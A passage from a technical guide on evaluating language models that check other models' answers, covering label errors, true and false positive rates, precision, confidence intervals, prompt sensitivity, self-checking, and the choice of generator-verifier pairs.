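The verifier accepts every correct answer, including those with the wrong label, and each of these counts as a false positive. With the stronger generator, half of the answers labeled incorrect are actually correct, so a perfect verifier appears to accept half of all wrong answers. If the generator's accuracy is a and the share of flipped labels is e, the apparent FPR of a perfect verifier is

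ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

Stronger generators therefore require more accurate labels. To keep the apparent FPR at 5% or less, at most about 1.3% of labels can be wrong when the generator is right 80% of the time, and at most about 0.3% when it is right 95% of the time. The apparent TPR stays close to 99% or above in both columns of the table.

Real label errors are rarely random. If a rule-based grader rejects 14% of correct answers and never accepts an incorrect one, a perfect verifier's apparent FPR is 36% with the weaker generator and 73% with the stronger one. Unit tests that accept 15% of incorrect programs distort the results much less. The verifier's apparent FPR stays at zero, and its apparent TPR falls to 96% with the weaker generator and 99% with the stronger one.

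Grading errors also cluster by question, since one bad reference answer can affect the grading of every answer to that question. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on answers to the same question. At that correlation, eight answers to one question gave about as much information about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent answers. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation, but grading one answer to each of 500 questions will still usually give a more dependable result than grading ten answers to each of 50.

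### Auditing the labels

Checking every label by hand is rarely practical, but the verifier can help find the bad ones. In the example with the stronger generator, the perfect verifier disagrees with 100 of the 2,000 labels, and all 100 are wrong. A real verifier makes errors too, so a person has to decide each case. A workable audit has four steps:

1. Collect every answer on which the verdict and the label disagree, and add a random sample of those on which they agree.
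2. Shuffle these answers and give them to a qualified reviewer without showing the verdicts or labels.
3. Have the reviewer decide whether the question is well posed and its reference answer correct, and only then whether the generator's answer is correct. Ansari and colleagues followed this order.
4. Correct the labels and recalculate the verifier's rates. If a question or its reference answer is at fault, repair or remove it for all the answers to that question.

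The sample of agreements is essential because reviewing only disagreements can change labels only in the verifier's favor and misses cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong. For example, a generator and a verifier may share a misconception with the expert who wrote the reference answer. Audits that re-examine only answers marked wrong, as in *TheoPhysEval*, similarly miss wrong answers that match a wrong reference.

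It is best to sample accepted and rejected answers separately. In the same example, the verdict and the label agree on 1,805 accepted answers but only 95 rejected ones, so a simple random sample of 200 would include about 10 rejections. The reviewer could instead check all 95 rejections and a sample of 200 acceptances. If 4 of those 200 had the wrong label, the estimate for all 1,805 would be about 36 wrong labels. If none did, the true error rate among the 1,805 could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The corrected FPR and TPR should include these estimated errors as well as the ones the reviewer found.

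## Running and scoring a single-turn check

A single-turn check is quick to run once the labels are reliable. The results are harder to interpret, because some of the usual percentages measure the verifier while others depend heavily on how often the generator was right.

### The procedure

1. Sample the same number of answers to every question. Qi and colleagues drew 8 answers per puzzle. The sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, has to be above zero, or the answers will be nearly identical.
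2. Label every answer and record the generator's accuracy before setting any answers aside.
3. Choose which answers to show the verifier: either a random sample or equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
4. Give the verifier one question and one answer at a time, in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt throughout.
5. Have a program read the verdicts and count the responses that lack one.
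6. Count the four outcomes, then calculate the TPR and FPR. Everything else follows from these two rates and the generator's accuracy.

A prompt for the puzzles might read: "Here are a puzzle and a proposed solution. Check the solution against each person's statement and explain what you find. Then end with one of these two lines: VERDICT: CORRECT or VERDICT: INCORRECT." The explanation comes first because a model writes its text in order, and checking done after the verdict could not change it. Lu and colleagues also asked for reasoning before the verdict, because earlier work had found this more stable than a multiple-choice format.

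The program should look for the whole phrase at the end of the response. If it searches only for "CORRECT", it will also find that word inside "INCORRECT" and count rejections as acceptances.

Some responses contain no verdict, often because the model ran out of space. Suppose a verifier accepts 60 of 100 correct answers, rejects 20 and gives no verdict on the other 20. Lu and colleagues discard such responses, which would make the TPR 75%. Zhou and colleagues count each one as half an acceptance, which would make it 70%. Counting them as rejections would make it 60%, and this rule best matches a system that uses only accepted answers. Discarding them is risky because a verifier is more likely to run out of space on hard questions, which then drop out of the results. It helps to report the number of missing verdicts separately for correct and incorrect answers.

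Discarding blank answers also inflates the generator's accuracy. If the generator answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 75% with the blanks discarded, but a user would get a correct answer only 60% of the time.

### A balanced sample or the natural mix

A random sample of the generator's answers has correct and incorrect ones in roughly the proportions the generator produces. A balanced sample has equal numbers of each, which helps when incorrect answers are scarce.

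The TPR, FPR and TNR measured on one kind of sample can also apply to the other, because each is calculated from only correct or only incorrect answers. Precision does not, because it depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct. In the balanced sample of Qi and colleagues, the untrained Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect answers, so 55% of the accepted answers were correct, but that figure applies only to a generator that is right half the time.

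Even the TPR changes if the experimenter balances correct and incorrect answers within each question. Zhou and colleagues showed the verifier four of each per problem where they could. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers to easy questions and 50% of those to hard ones. Without balancing, nine out of ten correct answers come from easy questions, so the TPR is 86%. With four correct answers per question, easy and hard questions count equally and the TPR is 70%.

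The 70% figure is useful for studying how verification works across questions, but it understates the share of the generator's correct answers that the verifier would accept in use. Weighting each sampled answer by the number of answers it represents corrects for this. If the sample includes 4 of the 58 correct answers to a question, each of the 4 counts as 14.5 answers.

### From the two rates to precision

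Suppose the generator's accuracy is *a*. Out of all its answers, the verifier accepts a share *a* × TPR that are correct and a share (1 − *a*) × FPR that are incorrect. Precision is the correct part of this total:

precision = *a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR)

Gemma 3 4B solved 31% of the puzzles on average, so 1,000 of its answers would include 310 correct and 690 incorrect ones. As a verifier, it accepted 52% of correct answers (its TPR) and 42% of incorrect ones (its FPR), so it would accept about 161 correct and 290 incorrect answers. Its precision would be 161 / 451, or 36%.

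Qi and colleagues then trained the model for one round on preferences derived from its own verdicts, and repeated the check:

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 26 | 24 | 21 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, self-trained | 31 | 19 | 9 | 41 |

The TPR rose to 62% and the FPR fell to 18%. On the same 1,000 answers, the self-trained verifier would accept about 192 correct and 124 incorrect ones, for a precision of 61%. Most of the improvement comes from the lower FPR, since precision would have been 40% if only the TPR had changed.

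Verifier gain is precision minus the generator's accuracy. The next table shows precision and verifier gain at three generator accuracies. These are roughly the untrained model's accuracies on puzzles with two or three people (62%), all puzzles (31%) and puzzles with six to eight people (10%).

| Generator accuracy | Precision, untrained verifier | Gain | Precision, self-trained verifier | Gain |
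|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 67% | 5 points | 85% | 23 points |
| 31% | 36% | 5 points | 61% | 30 points |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 28% | 18 points |

With the weakest generator, 72% of the answers accepted by the self-trained verifier would still be wrong.

The table uses the same verifier rates in every row, but the true rates are unlikely to stay the same. The 100 answers were to training-set puzzles, which had only two or three people in the main experiments. The bottom row therefore applies rates that probably come from small puzzles to much larger ones. If the self-trained verifier's FPR were 30% on the larger puzzles, precision there would be 19% instead of 28%. The self-trained model may also have trained on some of the puzzles used to test it, which could make its rates better than they would be on new puzzles.

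The rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The difference between its TPR and FPR was 38 percentage points on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 9 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions the differences were 52 and 40 points, and chance could explain the gap between them. An experimenter who changes the generator should therefore measure the verifier's rates again.

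The same arithmetic can be run backward to estimate the generator's accuracy on unlabeled questions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that needs only the share of answers accepted and the verifier's two rates:

*a* = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the self-trained Gemma accepted 45% of the answers, the estimated accuracy would be 61%. If it accepted 48%, the estimate would rise to 68%. The untrained model's true and false positive rates are so close together that the same change would move its estimate from 30% to 60%, which makes a verifier this weak useless for estimating accuracy.

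### Why plain accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can rank a verifier that catches no mistakes above one that catches most of them. If the generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer scores 95%, while one that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of incorrect ones scores only 89.5%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the two rates:

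balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 50% for the first verifier and 85% for the second. For Gemma 3 4B, self-training raises it from 55% to 72%. Plain accuracy gives the same two figures for Gemma only because the sample had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. With a generator that is right 10% of the time, the self-trained model's plain accuracy would be 80%, lower than the 90% it could get by rejecting every answer.

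*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from safety testing in which 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scored higher on plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but lower on balanced accuracy, 75% to 81%. In 75% of 100,000 simulated scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking a set of models, compared with 68% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

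Ranking models by balanced accuracy can also mislead when they will be used to filter answers. Suppose one verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%, and another has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 75%, but with a generator that is right half the time, the first has a precision of 69% and the second 86%. Balanced accuracy depends on the difference between TPR and FPR, while precision depends on their ratio for a given generator accuracy. However, the second verifier accepts 35% of answers instead of 65%, so the generator needs about 2.9 attempts on average to get one accepted, compared with 1.5 for the first.

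Verifier gain is therefore the better score for a system that keeps only accepted answers. It should always appear next to the generator's accuracy, which limits how large the gain can be. If the generator is right 95% of the time, a perfect verifier can raise the accuracy of the accepted answers by only 5 points.

### Does verifier gain predict the benefit of resampling?

A single-turn check takes less compute than running a full system that keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain measured in the check predicts the full system's improvement. They used 12 models as both generators and verifiers, which gave 144 pairs, including each model with itself. For each problem, the generator made up to ten attempts and stopped at the first one the verifier accepted. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last attempt counted as the answer.

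Pairs with a higher verifier gain did improve more, and the correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three. This is expected because precision measures the accuracy of accepted answers, and after only a few attempts some questions have no accepted answer. For example, the self-trained Gemma verifier accepts 32% of answers from a generator that is right 31% of the time on every puzzle. After three attempts, about a third of the puzzles would still have no accepted answer, and overall accuracy would be 47%. After ten attempts, only 2% would have none, and accuracy would reach 60%, close to the limit of 61% set by the verifier's precision.

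A correlation shows that verifier gain puts the pairs in roughly the right order, but not that the predicted gains are the right size. They may be too high, because precision is calculated over the accepted answers to all questions pooled together. Easy questions produce more correct answers, so they count for more in precision than they do in resampling, which ends with one answer per question and so counts every question equally.

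The effect is large for the puzzles. The generator is right 62% of the time on puzzles with two or three people, 31% with four or five and about 10% with six to eight. If the self-trained verifier's rates are the same in each group, its precision is 85%, 61% and 28%. The average over the seven puzzle sizes is about 54%, compared with the 61% predicted from the overall accuracy. Differences in difficulty within each group would lower this average further. If the generator never solves a puzzle, any answer the verifier accepts for it is wrong.

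Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating, for each question, the share of accepted answers that are correct, then averaging over questions. If the verifier rejects every answer to a question, they use the generator's unfiltered accuracy instead. The method needs many answers per question, but it gives a more realistic estimate of what resampling would achieve.

### How uncertain the rates are

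With 26 of 50 correct answers accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the TPR runs from about 39% to 65%. This is a Wilson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small samples, along with a simple Bayesian interval. In the paper's simulations, the usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, was too narrow. With 100 questions, it contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. The usual interval also has zero width when a verifier accepts all or none of the answers. If a verifier accepts none of 20 incorrect answers, the usual interval for the FPR includes only 0%, while the Wilson interval goes up to 16%. The Python library SciPy can calculate Wilson intervals.

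The other intervals show which of Gemma's improvements to believe:

| | Untrained | 95% interval | Self-trained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 52% | 39–65% | 62% | 48–74% |
| FPR | 42% | 29–56% | 18% | 10–31% |
| Precision at 31% accuracy | 36% | 27–46% | 61% | 45–74% |

The fall in the FPR is probably real on these puzzles, but the rise in the TPR could easily be chance. The precision intervals are wide because they combine the uncertainty in both rates, and they would be wider still if the generator's accuracy were uncertain. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 answers of the type that rate covers, and estimating it to within 5 points takes nearly 400.

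These calculations treat every answer as independent, but verdicts on answers to the same question tend to be wrong together, as grading errors do. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to work out their own solution and compare the answer with it. If that solution is wrong, the verifier may well reject every correct answer to the question, and ten such rejections are closer to one independent error than to ten.

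A standard formula, given for example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), estimates how much information is lost. If there are *n* answers, *m* for each question, and the correlation between verdicts on the same question is ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For example, 200 correct answers to 50 puzzles, four per puzzle, with a correlation of 0.3 within each puzzle, provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The formula should be applied separately to correct and incorrect answers, since the verifier may be more consistent on one kind than the other.

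Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Miller also shows why extra answers per question soon stop helping. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the generator's estimated accuracy by a third, but even an unlimited number of answers would reduce it by only two-thirds. Adding more questions can reduce the variance beyond that limit.

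The easiest solution is a bootstrap, which recalculates the rates on many random resamples of the data. Each resample has to draw whole questions, with all their answers and verdicts, instead of single answers. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can do this. With only a few dozen questions, the result still needs caution, because Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals in small samples. If there are enough questions, showing the verifier only one answer per question, either correct or incorrect, avoids the problem altogether.

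### How much the prompt matters

An interval accounts only for chance in sampling questions and answers. Rewording the verifier prompt can change the result by more than the interval suggests. Qi and colleagues tried four prompts, one dataset-specific and three generic, on 60 questions from each of two datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to the correct answers, supplied the labels. The table gives the share of verdicts that were right, averaged over three runs.

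| Prompt | Gemma 3 4B, puzzles | Gemma 3 27B, puzzles | Gemma 3 4B, mathematics | Gemma 3 27B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the dataset | 53% | 68% | 85% | 92% |
| Generic 1 | 58% | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Generic 2 | 58% | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Generic 3 | 60% | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The larger model's scores on the puzzles differed by 22 points, or about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller model's scores differed by only 7 points, which could be due to chance.

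Surprisingly, the prompt written for the puzzles did worst on them with both models. With the larger model, 85% of the accepted answers were correct, so most of the errors must have been rejections of correct answers. This may be because the prompt included an instruction to reject solutions with unsupported conclusions. If the labels reflected only the final answer, rejecting such a solution would count as an error whenever its answer was right.

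No prompt was best for every model and task. The third generic prompt had the highest score with the small model on puzzles, but the lowest with both models on mathematics. An experimenter should therefore choose the prompt on a separate set of questions, because choosing it on the test questions favors whichever prompt was luckiest. With four equally good prompts and 60 questions, luck alone could raise the winner's score by up to about 6 points.

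Comparisons between scores may hold up better than the scores when the prompt changes. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first. Under all three prompts, verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems and caught a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger generators.

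## Choosing which model checks which

A verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers, as with Mistral Large above, so choosing a verifier requires knowing what makes some pairs of models work better than others.

### Difficult questions and strong generators

Zhou and colleagues studied this on 12 benchmarks, with 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each answered every problem 64 times. Each of the 15 models then judged samples of answers from every model, including itself, which gave 225 generator-verifier pairs. A problem counted as easy if the models usually solved it.

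Verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct answers to hard problems than to easy ones, probably because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. In one hard problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags match again. The generator correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 and rejected the answer. Another model checked GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers for this kind of mistake and found it in 39.1% of the rejections on hard problems. Such mistakes therefore explain much of the low acceptance rate, but probably not all of it.

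The generator's strength mainly affected how well verifiers caught wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B's FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 83% for the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep difficulty from distorting the comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Some of the increase may be because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are related models, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend.

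Weak generators tend to make mistakes that are visible in their written reasoning. When asked how likely two randomly chosen primes are to have an even sum, Llama 3.1 8B correctly wrote that one case gives an odd sum, but then counted that case among the even ones and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this answer. A stronger generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently, which leaves no contradiction for the verifier to find.

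The verifier's own problem-solving skill helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with it. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy soon levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one hard group and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. A benchmark score is therefore a reasonable way to choose a verifier for problems of medium difficulty, but not to choose between two models that both solve almost every problem.

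A verifier can help a weak generator more than a strong one because the weak generator's mistakes are easier to catch. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points, closing 75.7% of the gap. This was a favorable case, since GPT-4o usually closed 30–50% of the gap between two generators over all the problems in a subject.

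Having a small model answer and a stronger one check can also save money. On the same 181 problems, the small Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone. With GPT-4o as its verifier, it was right 95.4% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o answering by itself (95.2%). GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens (pieces of words) per judgment, compared with 482 per answer.

Using a stronger verifier did not always help. With strong generators, and on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o improved accuracy only slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither improved it by more than about 10 points.

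### A model checking its own answers

A verifier that compares answers with its own solution will also accept a wrong answer if it has made the same mistake. Suppose it solves a question with probability *s*, and that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability *m*. For that question,

TPR = *s*

FPR = (1 − *s*) × *m*

If two models each solve a puzzle 60% of the time, and their answers match 10% of the time when both are wrong, the FPR is 4% and 96% of the accepted answers are correct. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the FPR rises to 24% and precision falls to 79%. Two unrelated models might resemble the first case, and two runs of the same model the second. Real verifiers also look for faults in the reasoning, so these formulas cover only part of what they do.

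In an extreme case, this kind of checking is worse than guessing. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. It also accepts half of the wrong answers if the generator's mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 50% on hard text-reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

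Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by other models, testing 37 models from seven families (groups of related models, such as Llama 3) on nine benchmarks. The main comparison used the 21 models that were trained further after pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from other models in its family, and largest when it checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems had a higher FPR when checking their own answers or those of other models in their family, but a slightly lower FPR when checking answers from other families.

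However, these averages do not isolate the effect of the generator and verifier being related. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is also strong, so there are fewer mistakes to remove and they are harder to spot. When it checks models from other families, many of the generators are weaker. A fair comparison would give each verifier the same wrong answers.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) describes such an experiment with medical questions about images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, which all six had helped to produce, without being told which model wrote each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was overall and how easy each generator's mistakes were to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own mistakes than other models', with odds 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. A verifier that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would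 therefore accept 37% to 68% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

Similarity also matters between different models. Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 models by converting them into numerical vectors and measuring how closely each pair's vectors pointed in the same direction. Among the 108 pairs from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain from verification was smaller. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

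A family name is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. This study treated its "DeepSeek" models as a separate family from Qwen, although they were Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Counting how often two models give the same wrong answer is safer.

A verifier from another company can be useful even if it is weaker overall. Davidson and colleagues looked at factual questions where Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 disagreed and one of them was right. Gemini was right more often on every dataset, but GPT 5.4 was still right on a fair share of the questions.

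### Why reasoning models gain little from a second look

Lu and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length already check their work while answering, which leaves less for a separate check to find. They searched the generators' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from self-checking.

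The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The list of phrases included "wait", which shows that a model paused but not that it found a mistake. Post-training also reduced the self-checking gain of Qwen2.5, which hardly ever used these phrases. Something else must have contributed in its case, perhaps that fewer mistakes were left to remove.

Self-checking can still work if the check brings in something new, rather than merely asking the model whether its answer is correct. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several ways to do this with a single model. The verifier can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, or look up a source or redo a calculation for one doubtful claim. It can also use a list of checks that people have written or that earlier failures suggested, including requirements that every attempt overlooked. When only one model is available, these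 methods are worth trying before giving up on self-checking.

### Does self-checking improve as models grow?

Earlier research seems to contradict Lu and colleagues. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that self-checking became more useful as models received more pretraining. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is close to verifier gain but averages over questions:

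gap = average over questions of (accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers)

For example, if three of five answers to a question are correct, and the verifier accepts three answers of which two are correct, accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%. The gap for that question is 6.7 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement:

relative gap = average over questions of (accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers) / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

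Here the room for improvement is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7 / 40, or about 17%.

The next table gives the ordinary gap, in percentage points, for four Qwen2 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The verifier reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and Song and colleagues kept the answers that scored above a threshold.

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
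|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A larger verifier helps more for any given generator. With one small exception, the gap for a given verifier shrinks as the generator grows, and this trend agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings. When the smallest model checked the largest one's answers, the answers it kept were less accurate than the full set.

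When each model checks itself, the gaps are 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points, with no steady growth. Only the relative gap grew consistently with pretraining. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a large model can remove a bigger share of its mistakes but have fewer to remove. If filtering raises a small model's accuracy on every question from 60% to 66%, the gap is 6 points and the relative gap is 15%. If it raises a large model's accuracy on every question from 90% to 93%, the gap is 3 points but the relative gap is 30%.

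The studies also used different models. Song and colleagues used pretrained models with no further training, while the near-zero gains in Lu and colleagues' study came from models with extensive reasoning training. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after this training and found that it reduced the gain from self-checking but increased the gain from checking models in other families. Both findings can therefore be true. More pretraining helps a model catch a larger share of its own mistakes, and later reasoning training leaves little for a separate self-check to add.

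An older study, *Self-[In]Correct* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with these results. Models up to GPT-4 Turbo chose the best of several of their own answers. In 54 of 56 experiments, their choices were not significantly better than picking at random. Stronger models tended to do a little better.

The task can matter more than the size of the model. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, Qwen2 models gained less than 1 point from checking themselves, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Someone who does not know a fact can rarely tell whether an answer is right. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72B model solved only 9%, but checking its own answers added 17 points. The three smaller models gained nothing, although a Sudoku solution is easy to check in principle. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than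 in subjects that depend on knowledge.

### Newer models and real mistakes

Most of this evidence comes from older open models answering questions with short answers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested newer models on a very different task, checking citations. The verifier reads a reference to a scientific paper and decides whether it is genuine. Some false references were real ones with a detail changed, such as the authors or the title. GPT-5.1 wrote others from scratch.

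The table shows how often three models rejected each kind of reference when they had no access to a database. (Kim and colleagues use "false positive" for a genuine reference that the verifier rejects, which is a false negative here.)

| Verifier | Genuine references rejected | Altered references rejected | Model-written fakes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53% | 87% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 94% | 72% |
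| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 85% | 66% |

Model-written fakes were the hardest for all three, and also harder than false references collected from published papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 could barely tell them from genuine references, rejecting 72% of the fakes and 70% of the genuine ones. Its rejection rates for altered and genuine references differed by 24 points, so a test that used only altered references as fakes would have made it look like a much better verifier.

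GPT-5.1 showed no clear sign of being especially lenient toward its own fakes. It rejected them 19 percentage points less often than altered references, compared with a gap of 14 points for Qwen and 22 for DeepSeek. The two groups of references also contained different kinds of error, so the table does not show how much of the difficulty comes from a model having written the fakes.

Kim and colleagues also tested verifiers on references that ChatGPT had produced in literature reviews and that researchers had checked by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 94% of the false references from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from GPT-4. GPT-4 invented papers less often, and more of its errors were wrong authors on real papers. All four language models tested as verifiers caught a smaller share of GPT-4's errors. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. These results show it with a more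 recent verifier and with mistakes that nobody had designed for a test.

Newer models show a similar weakness in advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, at a very high reasoning setting, on both writing and judging proofs. The model made relatively few errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs, but it missed many such errors in the proofs it judged.

### Retesting when the generator changes

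People who use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one should expect more missed errors than tests on weaker generators suggest. For example, a team might find that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers (its FPR), then use it to check Qwen3-32B, where it accepts 83% of the wrong answers. The table assumes that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and that the stronger generator is right 80% of the time.

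| Per 1,000 answers from the stronger generator | Expected from the test | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 64 | 166 |
| Precision | 92% | 81% |
| Verifier gain | 12 points | 1 point |

The team expects to catch 136 of the 200 mistakes but catches only 34. Ordinary use would not reveal this. The verifier accepts 89% of all answers instead of the expected 78%, which the team might well take as a sign that the new generator is better than they thought.

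*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for this reason that the FPR has to be measured on the generator's own mistakes, rather than on artificial mistakes or another model's. An average FPR can also hide a group of mistakes that the verifier accepts almost every time. A verifier with an FPR of 30% might accept each wrong answer with a probability of 30%, or it might always accept the same 30% of wrong answers and always reject the rest. In the second case, running the verifier again would not catch any more mistakes.

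A test for choosing a pair can be fairly small:

1. Collect answers from the generator that will be in use, on questions of the intended kind and difficulty, and label them.
2. Give the same answers to every candidate verifier. Include the generator itself, in a fresh conversation, and at least one model from another family.
3. Compare the TPR, FPR and verifier gain of the candidates on half of the questions, and choose one.
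4. Measure the chosen verifier again on the other half, because the winner's first score will probably be a little too high.
5. Repeat the measurement whenever the generator changes.

Thirty wrong answers from the new generator would be enough to detect a change as large as the one in the table. If the verifier accepted 25 of them, the 95% interval for its FPR would be 66% to 93%, far above the expected 32%. If the generator makes few mistakes, harder questions will produce wrong answers faster. Harder questions can also lower the TPR, so the correct answers used to measure it should still come from questions of ordinary difficulty.

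The verifier can change too, even if its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through a hosted service on the same references in May and September 2026, and the share of genuine references it rejected rose from 7% to 15%. Teams that rely on a hosted verifier should keep a fixed set of labeled answers and retest the verifier on them from time to time.

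## Combining several verdicts and rationing oracle labels

Even a well-chosen verifier makes mistakes. Combining several verdicts on each answer corrects some of them, but not the ones that all the verdicts share. Oracle labels can reveal those, but they are often expensive, so an experimenter has to decide which answers to label.

### Asking one verifier many times

A verifier that samples its words may accept an answer on one pass and reject it on the next. Qi and colleagues therefore ran the verifier 16 times on each answer. They set a threshold τ and used this rule:

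- If the share of passes that accept is at least τ, the answer counts as correct.
- If the share that reject is at least τ, it counts as incorrect.
- Otherwise they discard the answer.

With their usual threshold of 0.6, at least 10 of the 16 passes have to agree, so answers with 7, 8 or 9 acceptances drop out. The table shows how this affects answers with different probabilities of being accepted on a single pass, assuming the passes on each answer are independent.

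| Chance of acceptance on one pass | Counts as correct | Discarded | Counts as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.7% | 17% | 82% |
| 50% | 23% | 55% | 23% |
| 70% | 82% | 17% | 0.7% |

Voting over several verdicts makes the verifier's more common verdict on each answer even more common. This helps reject a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 30% of the time, but a wrong answer that it accepts 70% of the time is then accepted 82% of the time.

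In a smaller test, Qi and colleagues took the majority verdict from three passes and discarded nothing. Across 16 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, this changed the share of correct verdicts by between −1.1 and +1.7 percentage points. The verifiers probably repeated most of their mistakes from pass to pass.

A higher threshold gives more reliable verdicts but discards more answers. At 0.8, 13 of the 16 passes have to agree, and the discarded share in the top and bottom rows of the table rises from 17% to 75%. Qi and colleagues found that this could leave too little data for training. Gemma 3 12B solved 51.1% of the puzzles after training with a threshold of 0.6, but 47.5% with 0.8, the same as with no training. The method also takes a lot of compute, because running 16 passes on each of 8 answers requires 128 verifier calls per puzzle.

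### Weighting different verifiers

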